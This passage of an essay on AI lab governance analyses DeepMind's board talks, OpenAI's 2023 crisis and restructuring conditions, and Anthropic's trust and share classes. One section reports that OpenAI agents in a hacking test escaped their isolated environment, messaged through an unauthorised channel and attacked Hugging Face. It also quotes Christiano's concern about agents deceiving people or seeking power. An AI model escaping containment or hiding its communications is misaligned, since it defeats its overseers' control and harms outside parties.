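| The independents propose something that both companies oppose | 3 to 6 | DeepMind's and Alphabet's |

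The independents would thus have held the deciding votes when the laboratory and its owner disagreed. If Alphabet wanted to release a system that DeepMind thought unsafe, any two independents could have settled the matter by voting with the same side. The neutral member of a German coal or steel board has a similar role, but persuading two of three independents is harder than persuading one neutral member.

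But the independents could not have stopped anything that DeepMind and Alphabet both wanted. The two would often have agreed, because DeepMind's researchers wanted to build AGI and Alphabet wanted to profit from it. Together they could have outvoted the independents six to three on a plan to keep a powerful system secret, or to give a few executives sole use of it. The independents would at least have known about the plan, but their duty of confidentiality might have kept them from warning anyone else.

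If decisions about AGI had required seven votes out of nine, DeepMind and Alphabet would have needed the vote of at least one independent director. But Alphabet's three directors could also have blocked any decision, as could DeepMind's three. A deadlock would have left the technology with whoever already held it, which in practice meant Google. The alternative was to require the consent of two independent directors for a short list of decisions, such as releasing or transferring an AGI system. That would have made the independent directors' review binding without giving either company a new veto.

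The balance also depended on the DeepMind directors remaining independent of Alphabet, which needed only two votes beyond its own three. If a board seat came with a senior job at DeepMind, and Alphabet could decide who held that job, it could have gained those votes by replacing two people. Alphabet could also have gradually replaced the independent directors if it had a say in whether they were reappointed. If one director was absent, the remaining eight could have tied at four votes each, and a chair with a casting vote would have decided the matter.

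### The global interest company

By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the full contracts. Term sheets usually don't bind either side on those points, so agreeing to one would have shown that Google was willing to discuss the idea seriously but would have given the founders little to enforce.

The founders also wanted to turn DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company". British law has no such category, so they planned to use an existing form, the company limited by guarantee, which is common among charities and clubs. The members of such a company each promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if it fails. It has no shares, so nobody can gain control by buying stock, and there are no shareholders expecting dividends or a rising share price.

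The Wall Street Journal reported part of this plan in 2021. According to its report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. The Journal's sources, people familiar with the plan, are also unnamed, but its account supports Mallaby's on the central point.

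The members of a guarantee company can normally appoint and remove its directors, much as shareholders do elsewhere, so having no shares does not by itself make the company independent. If Alphabet had been the only member, it could have dismissed the three independent directors as easily as before and would have stayed in charge of DeepMind. The 3-3-3 board would have needed membership rules to prevent this, such as a separate class of members with the sole right to choose and remove the independent directors.

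Money was another problem. Hoffman offered $1 billion, more than Google had paid for DeepMind, but Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, about $360 million at that year's exchange rate. At that pace, Hoffman's money would have lasted less than three years. The loss would have been larger without the £54 million that DeepMind billed to other Alphabet companies that year, and an independent DeepMind might also have had to pay for computing power that Google supplied.

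Hoffman's offer could not make Google sell, either. It could have helped the founders start again elsewhere if enough researchers had followed them, but Google would have kept the patents, the code and the name. The offer would have been more useful to the founders in 2013, when they and their investors still owned the company and could have refused Google's bid.

### How the talks ended

Google showed in 2018 how quickly it could reorganise DeepMind. Suleyman had set up DeepMind's health division in 2016 and, because it used hospital patients' records, created an Independent Review Panel of people from British health care and technology. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division into a new unit, Google Health. Hodson found from freedom of information requests that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient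 data would never be linked with Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contracts would move to Google without the hospitals' consent, and that the change did not allow Google to use the data in its other products.

The panel had not been able to prevent this. One member, Mike Bracken, had already left in December 2017. Several unnamed people said he left because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. They also said he had asked Suleyman for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended the arrangement by saying that members could speak openly because they had no duty of confidentiality. He had a point, but being free to criticise a decision publicly is of limited use if the panel learns of it at the same time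 as everyone else.

The talks over DeepMind itself continued for more than two years after that. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to win a more independent structure was over, according to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses instead. According to The Verge, Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal story, identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. The Verge described the council as reportedly the company's highest review board.

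The founders had wanted outsiders to hold the balance between DeepMind and Alphabet, but Google's offer gave its own executives most of the board seats. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and was proud to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet’s full support". That autonomy let DeepMind run its own research but gave it no right to refuse an instruction from its owner.

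### Oversight at Google DeepMind now

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). The merged unit, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models used throughout Google's products. Even if the 2014 agreement is still in force, the merger makes it harder to apply, because the agreement covered DeepMind's own core technology and an AGI system built today would combine the work of both groups with Google's data and chips.

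Google DeepMind described two internal councils in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025). The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led DeepMind's work on responsibility. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who has worried about AGI for longer than most people in the industry, leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. Employees run both councils, and no outsider has a vote on either.

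The councils also apply rules that Google can change. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The newsletter thezvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, called this "a cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like it would happen. On that account, the condition failed even though Hassabis was still running the laboratory.

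A 3-3-3 board might not have stopped the Pentagon contract. It could have blocked the contract only if its authority covered contracts for existing models as well as AGI, and even then Alphabet's three directors could have approved it with the votes of any two of the other six. But Alphabet would have had to persuade those two, and three outsiders would have heard the arguments before Google signed.

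More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June after months of lobbying inside the company. Some London staff began campaigning for a union in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service.

Without an independent board, the founders' remaining safeguard was their own influence inside Google, which may now be shrinking. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as he and Pichai announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Pichai. Hassabis presented the change as his own decision, one that would leave him time to shape how AGI turns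 out. Part of that effort concerns governments, and in July he called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

Three DeepMind engineers, whom Nolan did not name, saw the reorganisation as shifting power from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called it a small step in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news changed little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the unit in practice. If so, Hassabis had lost much of his control over daily decisions before the announcement. Google has described his new role as chair as advising and working on strategy. It has not mentioned any right to overrule Pichai or Kavukcuoglu, though a chair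 can have real authority.

Google also planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September, which would put the team closer to the company's lobbyists, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some people inside Google feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The team had always worked for Google, so the move would not remove an outside check. But its staff may find it harder to report dangers candidly when their managers are also responsible for the company's political interests.

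### Whether the founders ever had the leverage

Mallaby takes the episode as evidence that even favourable conditions were not enough. The conditions do look favourable, since the founders cared about who controlled AGI and spent years on the question. Page, who ran Alphabet for much of that time, sympathised with them and had said that he built Google to found an AI company. DeepMind's staff were loyal to Hassabis, its successes brought Google good publicity, and a billionaire had offered money. Mallaby's reading suggests that if outside control of AGI could not be arranged there, it will be very hard to arrange anywhere.

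A simpler explanation is that Google already owned DeepMind when the founders asked for the 3-3-3 board, and nothing made public shows that Google had any legal duty to agree. The founders were asking Alphabet to give up control of a company it had bought and was paying hundreds of millions of pounds a year to run. Campaign GM had faced a similar problem with General Motors' shareholders.

The order of events supports this explanation. The founders reportedly got a signed contract while they could still refuse to sell. After the sale, they got a term sheet, years of discussion and finally a board of Google executives. Google's sympathy for their aims may not have changed much, but the founders could no longer take the company elsewhere.

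DeepMind's founders still had some leverage because Google needed their researchers. Hodson thought this gave Hassabis considerable power, since Google would rather employ the researchers through DeepMind than lose them to Facebook or Apple. This may explain why Google kept talking for so long. But a threat to leave works only if many people make it together and have somewhere to go. In 2023, many OpenAI staff threatened together to leave unless Altman returned, and they had jobs on offer at Microsoft. DeepMind's founders also had financial reasons to wait. An unnamed source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when they could leave with their full payment from the sale.

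The 2014 agreement is the main difficulty for the ownership explanation. If it was as strong as Hodson's source claimed, the founders did have legal leverage, at least over AGI itself. They may have wanted more because the agreement left Google free to direct everything until AGI existed. Or they may have come to doubt that they could enforce it against their own parent company. Google has not declared that it has built AGI, so the agreement has had no public test.

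Ownership still explains more of the outcome than Mallaby's reading does. DeepMind had nearly every advantage except a legal right to the board it wanted, so its failure is weak evidence about a company whose founders secure that right while they still have voting control. It suggests that founders should establish the independent seats, and decide who has the power to fill them, before they sell, even if a buyer then offers less or withdraws.

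## OpenAI's board and the conditions set by two attorneys general

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors owed their duty to a charitable purpose, an arrangement DeepMind's founders could not get from Google. They kept that board in charge when they began taking investors' money in 2019. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within days. Two years later the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI adopt a more conventional corporate structure, on conditions that preserve part of the nonprofit's control.

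### A board with no duty to investors

The nonprofit, whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because donations could not cover the cost of computing power. OpenAI capped investors' profits, promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit, and warned investors to think of their money as something close to a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites OpenAI's promise that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

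The directors therefore owed investors no duty of loyalty. They could defend a decision that wiped out most of the investors' money if they honestly believed it served the mission. When executives warned in 2023 that the company might collapse, one director, Helen Toner, reportedly answered that a collapse could be consistent with the mission.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The others were Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

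On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft heard the news only shortly before the public did.

Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse the decision. The directors talked to Altman but did not reinstate him, and on Sunday night they replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his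 part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

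The board kept its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and no court overturned its decision. The directors gave in because OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft, which also supplied the company's computing power. If the staff had left, the nonprofit might have kept control of a company with almost no employees.

### What the review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement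 that brought Altman back. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still describes the precise dynamics as contested.

A loss of trust can also be a safety problem, even when no particular model is at issue, because directors can't judge whether a model is safe if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

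When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, former directors and a former employee described raising concerns about safety processes, and Toner called the original mission "deeply related" to safety, as Courthouse News reported. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. A legal expert testifying for Musk said a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct if it had happened, according to Piedmont Exedra. His testimony did not establish that Altman had acted this way.

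### Whether the board was too weak or badly prepared

Toner and McCauley called on governments to regulate AI in an Economist article in May 2024. They had joined OpenAI's board hoping that the company's structure could be a model for other AI companies, but their experience had convinced them that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They still thought they had been right to dismiss Altman.

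Others blame the directors more than the structure. On this view, the board surprised its largest backer, told the staff almost nothing and had no successor whom employees would accept. WilmerHale also faulted the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor and Summers relied heavily on the firm's findings in their reply to Toner and McCauley in The Economist. A board that had documented its case and won over the senior staff might not have had to reverse its decision.

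Toner later explained that the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Better preparation might have persuaded more of the staff, who had heard only a vague accusation, but Microsoft's job offers and the planned share sale would still have given them reasons to side with Altman. The episode shows that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use if the staff will leave with him. It is weaker evidence that no board could have done better, because these directors used that right so clumsily.

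### How OpenAI changed its structure

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its business from its nonprofit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would focus on charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review, which she coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they raised concerns, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

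Critics doubted that the power to appoint directors would be enough. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (Dorff and Whitmer, 2025) called for a charter that put the mission first and for an independent enforcer with the resources to protect that mission. The enforcer could be the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts.

In September 2025 both attorneys general warned OpenAI's board about safety after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. Bonta called the deaths unacceptable and said OpenAI's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). The restructuring went ahead on 28 October, after both offices agreed not to object.

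The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the business, worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors.

The Foundation can also remove any of those directors, but according to Not For Private Gain, so can a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote, these shareholders have 74% of the votes, and about nine-tenths of those would be needed to remove a director without the Foundation's support. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Removal by shareholders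 would therefore be difficult, but a director who wanted to hold back a very profitable system could still lose her seat.

The overlap between the two boards is probably a larger weakness. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the PBC's board. The Foundation can dismiss the PBC's directors, but if the PBC neglected the mission, most of the people making that decision would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

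The Foundation's stake in the business was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The Foundation will receive extra shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaign worried that this rewards speed when caution might serve the public better.

### What the attorneys general required

Bonta set out his conditions in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection and listed her conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two sets largely match. The table shows the conditions that matter most for control and who can act if OpenAI breaks them.

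| Subject | Condition | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| PBC directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and can remove them | The Foundation, as owner of the Class N shares; the attorneys general if its directors neglect their duty |
| Safety and security decisions | PBC directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' returns | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general |
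| Model releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk limits | The Foundation, under a contract with the PBC; the attorneys general |
| Changes to the PBC | The Foundation must agree in writing before the PBC changes its mission, sells material assets or, with some exceptions, creates new shares that can elect directors | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
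| Advance notice | The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | California's attorney general |
| Resources | The PBC must give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge | The Foundation, whose board has the last word on what it needs; the attorneys general |
| Public reports | The PBC must report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | The attorneys general |

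The rule on safety decisions goes well beyond the balancing that Delaware law requires of PBC directors, but it applies only to "safety and security issues". Directors still apply the usual balancing to decisions about pricing, lobbying or whom to sell to, unless the decision also counts as a safety matter. OpenAI has not publicly explained where it draws the line. If OpenAI built AGI and its executives wanted to keep the strongest version for themselves, the Foundation could treat this as a security issue and refuse, but the executives could reply that it was a business decision about access.

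California also required the PBC's board to have a majority of independent directors, but it let that board decide who is independent. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. Senior PBC managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. These meetings give the state a regular chance to ask questions, which it did not have under the old structure.

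### What happens if OpenAI breaks a condition

Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The document has no schedule of fines and no automatic consequence for a breach, such as suspending a model or restoring the old structure. Bonta or a successor would have to sue, prove a breach and ask a judge for a remedy, most obviously an order to comply. OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, because ending the agreement takes both parties' written consent.

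The attorney general could also act if OpenAI misled him, because his decision not to object depended on the accuracy of the company's information and he reserved all his rights. Both attorneys general can also use their general authority over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that this would allow them to intervene if the Foundation's directors kept PBC directors who were undermining the mission, or allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

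Neither official can veto a release directly. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before a major change, which allows time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court. That may be long enough to contest a merger, but a decision about a model can take effect within hours. Members of the public are not parties to the agreement, so they probably couldn't sue under it.

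The Foundation could also give up its own powers, since nothing in the memorandum makes its control permanent. It can choose the PBC's directors only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board may decide to give those shares up. California would almost certainly get notice first, and the board would have to show that the decision served the mission. The new structure also drops OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI. The Foundation has no special claim to an AGI system beyond its safety powers and its choice of directors.

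### The Safety and Security Committee and Paul Christiano

The committee began as an advisory body with 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, led by four directors: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member.

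In September 2024 Altman left the committee, Kolter took over as chair, and OpenAI gave the committee authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, according to Fortune (2024). The restructuring kept the committee under the Foundation. Its chair may not sit on the PBC's board and so has no duty to shareholders, but he can attend the board's meetings and receives everything its directors regularly see.

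In November 2025 the committee had four members, and all except Kolter sat on the PBC's board. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to ensure that at least one more director served only the nonprofit.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will step aside from matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models.

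Christiano's appointment gives Delaware the two separate directors it asked for. California asked, in slightly different words, that "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office when OpenAI signed in October 2025, appointing a newcomer would not satisfy the clause. Bonta's office may well read it less strictly, since Christiano's appointment serves its evident purpose.

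In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three. He worries most that AI systems may soon automate AI research and so improve very rapidly, and that developers train agents to pursue rewards in ways that could lead the agents to deceive people or seek power. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

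He joined because he believes OpenAI could lower the risk considerably if it acted well, including by slowing development when necessary. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising its safety practices by joining, and asked outsiders to judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. He has the technical knowledge that Christopher Stone wanted in a director assigned to a single danger. But if the three other people who were on the committee in 2025 are still members, he and Kolter need one of their votes for a majority.

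### What the committee is known to have stopped

For more than a year, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had used its powers. Kolter declined to say in November 2025, citing confidentiality (Fortune, 2025). At the Musk trial in May 2026, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee had held up others by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

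Kolter's statement is the clearest public evidence that an AI company's safety committee has delayed a product. However, he did not identify the models or the dangers, and he described requests, not orders. The memorandum lets the committee order a halt, but if management has always agreed to wait, no one has seen what happens when it refuses.

A harder case came in July 2026, before any release, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's account shows several earlier chances to intervene. The agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed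 testing three days later. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack, and OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face reported it.

Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee's authority covers the company's safety processes during development and at release, so it could have asked for changes to the tests. But it could act only on a problem it knew about, and its members work part-time. The campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The memorandum gives the Foundation the right to demand such staff, so if it has none, its board is partly responsible.

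OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains these decisions and the delays to its GPT-6 Astra model, does not mention the committee. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November after holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, describes the company's safety determinations as "overseen by" the committee. That could mean the committee did anything from reading a summary to ordering the delay, so the phrase leaves it unclear who made the decision.

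### The committee's power beside the chief executive's

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then makes the decision. The committee can overrule a decision to release.

Altman therefore decides first, and a release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. If its members are uncertain, short of time or evenly divided, his decision is likely to stand. This order would matter less if the company needed the committee's approval before every release. California's memorandum calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety-related actions, which could amount to such a requirement. OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 board resolution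 that defines the committee's authority.

The committee's one clear advantage is that it may halt a model even when OpenAI's framework permits its release. Altman's decisions rest on that framework, which the company writes and can change. The difference became important with Astra, which OpenAI classed on 1 September 2026 as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, while also judging its safeguards sufficient for release. Not For Private Gain objected that the framework, last updated in April 2025, did not specify safeguards for that level. Without them, OpenAI was in effect setting the standard while applying it.

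OpenAI had acknowledged part of the problem in August, when it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported. If the new version requires less, the committee can still ask for more, but its members would have to insist on a stricter standard than the company's experts had adopted while depending on those experts for most of their information.

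### Musk's lawsuit and the public's part

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and award tens of billions of dollars in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. After a three-week trial, an advisory jury sided with Altman. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The ruling left the new structure and its leaders in place.

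It did not change OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, who can still enforce them. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so he may have meant only that it does not do research. But the Foundation's committee is supposed to be able to overrule the PBC on safety, and his description left that role out.

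The public has gained little direct influence from any of this. In 2025 OpenAI convened a commission of community leaders, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, to advise on the nonprofit's future. The commission urged it to involve communities in shaping AI and sharing its benefits. OpenAI responded with a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups. That money may help people use AI or prepare for its effects, but it gives them no say over the company's decisions. The California memorandum does not reserve a board seat for a representative of the public or let outsiders nominate one. The Foundation's existing directors choose new ones, as at most charities.

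## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust after the share sale

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets people with no financial stake in it choose most of its directors. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who would elect a growing share of the board. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under the prospectus for its share sale, the trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders have a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

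### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has places for five trustees. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which describes the original design, Anthropic said the trustees would have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and that the trust's terms would insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

The founders helped choose the first trustees, Stokel-Walker reports. Paul Christiano, an early trustee listed in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, Anthropic said when it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge.

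*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), quotes Anthropic's statement that trustees serve one year at a time. A short term makes it equally easy to drop a trustee who neglects the job and one who asks awkward questions. Anthropic also has a part in choosing successors, which may favour people its managers already trust.

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI programme at the University of Texas law school, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in picking the first trustees might help preserve Anthropic's mission, but also raised doubts about the trustees' independence.

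### Five classes of stock

The trust's power comes from one special share, called Class T. Anthropic has four other classes of common stock, and only one of the five is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table draws on two summaries of the prospectus, *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi).

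| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the total from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing directors for a majority of the seats, and little else |
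| E | Employees other than the founders | A limited set of special matters |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Classes F, T and E give their holders no claim on Anthropic's profits or assets. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer, so Google and Amazon can sell their stakes at full value but cannot use them to influence the board.

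The New York Times Company, one of Lichtenberg's comparisons, also has a separate class of stock that elects most of its directors. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the family that controls that class profits when the company does well.

### How the seven seats are filled

Before the share sale, common shareholders elected two of Anthropic's directors, and investors with preferred stock elected a third. The trust had the other four seats, but loops found one of them vacant on 7 October 2026. The trust had therefore elected three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

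The trust thus has a majority of the authorised seats, but it must keep all four of its seats filled to have a majority of the sitting directors. Thezvi also describes one of the four as "trickier" than the rest. If the trust needs anyone else's agreement to fill that seat, it fully controls only three, which is fewer than half.

Because of the sale, shareholders as a whole now elect directors to the remaining three seats, and the founders have most of the votes. Outside investors can no longer fill a seat on their own.

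### What the founders' votes decide

Each founder owns a fairly modest stake in Anthropic, which is one reason they wanted extra votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus, which calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

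A majority of the seven founders directs the whole Class F share, so four people can outvote everyone else who owns stock in the company. For example, if every public investor and three of the founders backed a rival candidate for the seat of Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, the other four founders could still keep her in it because they would control the entire 50.1%.

The same votes decide shareholder proposals. They could also block a takeover, and Anthropic warned investors that they might make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' percentage. Each founder who stays has one vote in Founder LLC, so if founders left, fewer people would share the same power. If five remained, three could decide how Founder LLC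 votes.

The Class F share lapses once most of the founders have gone. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on the prospectus carried by KSL. Only about a third of the directors would come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need at least two elections to replace most of the board.

The trust's influence should grow at that point, because no founder bloc will control the other three seats. With staggered terms, however, the trust would need an exception in the charter to keep replacing its directors whenever it saw fit. Without one, Delaware law lets shareholders remove members of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct.

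### A disputed model release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that could help attackers shut down power grids. Dario Amodei thinks the safeguards are good enough and wants to release it, but the company's safety researchers disagree.

Amodei can probably order the release himself, because a chief executive normally makes product decisions unless the board takes them over. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board make such a decision. The researchers also could not hold Amodei to a public promise to wait, because in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

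The directors could still stop him if they heard about the dispute in time. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and in October both of its members were directors elected by the trust. They would be the obvious people for the researchers to approach. The two directors would have to ask the full board for a vote to halt a release, unless the board had given them the right to halt it themselves.

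If all seven seats were filled, the four trust-elected directors could block the release by four votes to three, but Amodei could prevent this by persuading just one of them. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote could split three to three, and the October charter would have Amodei break the tie on his own decision.

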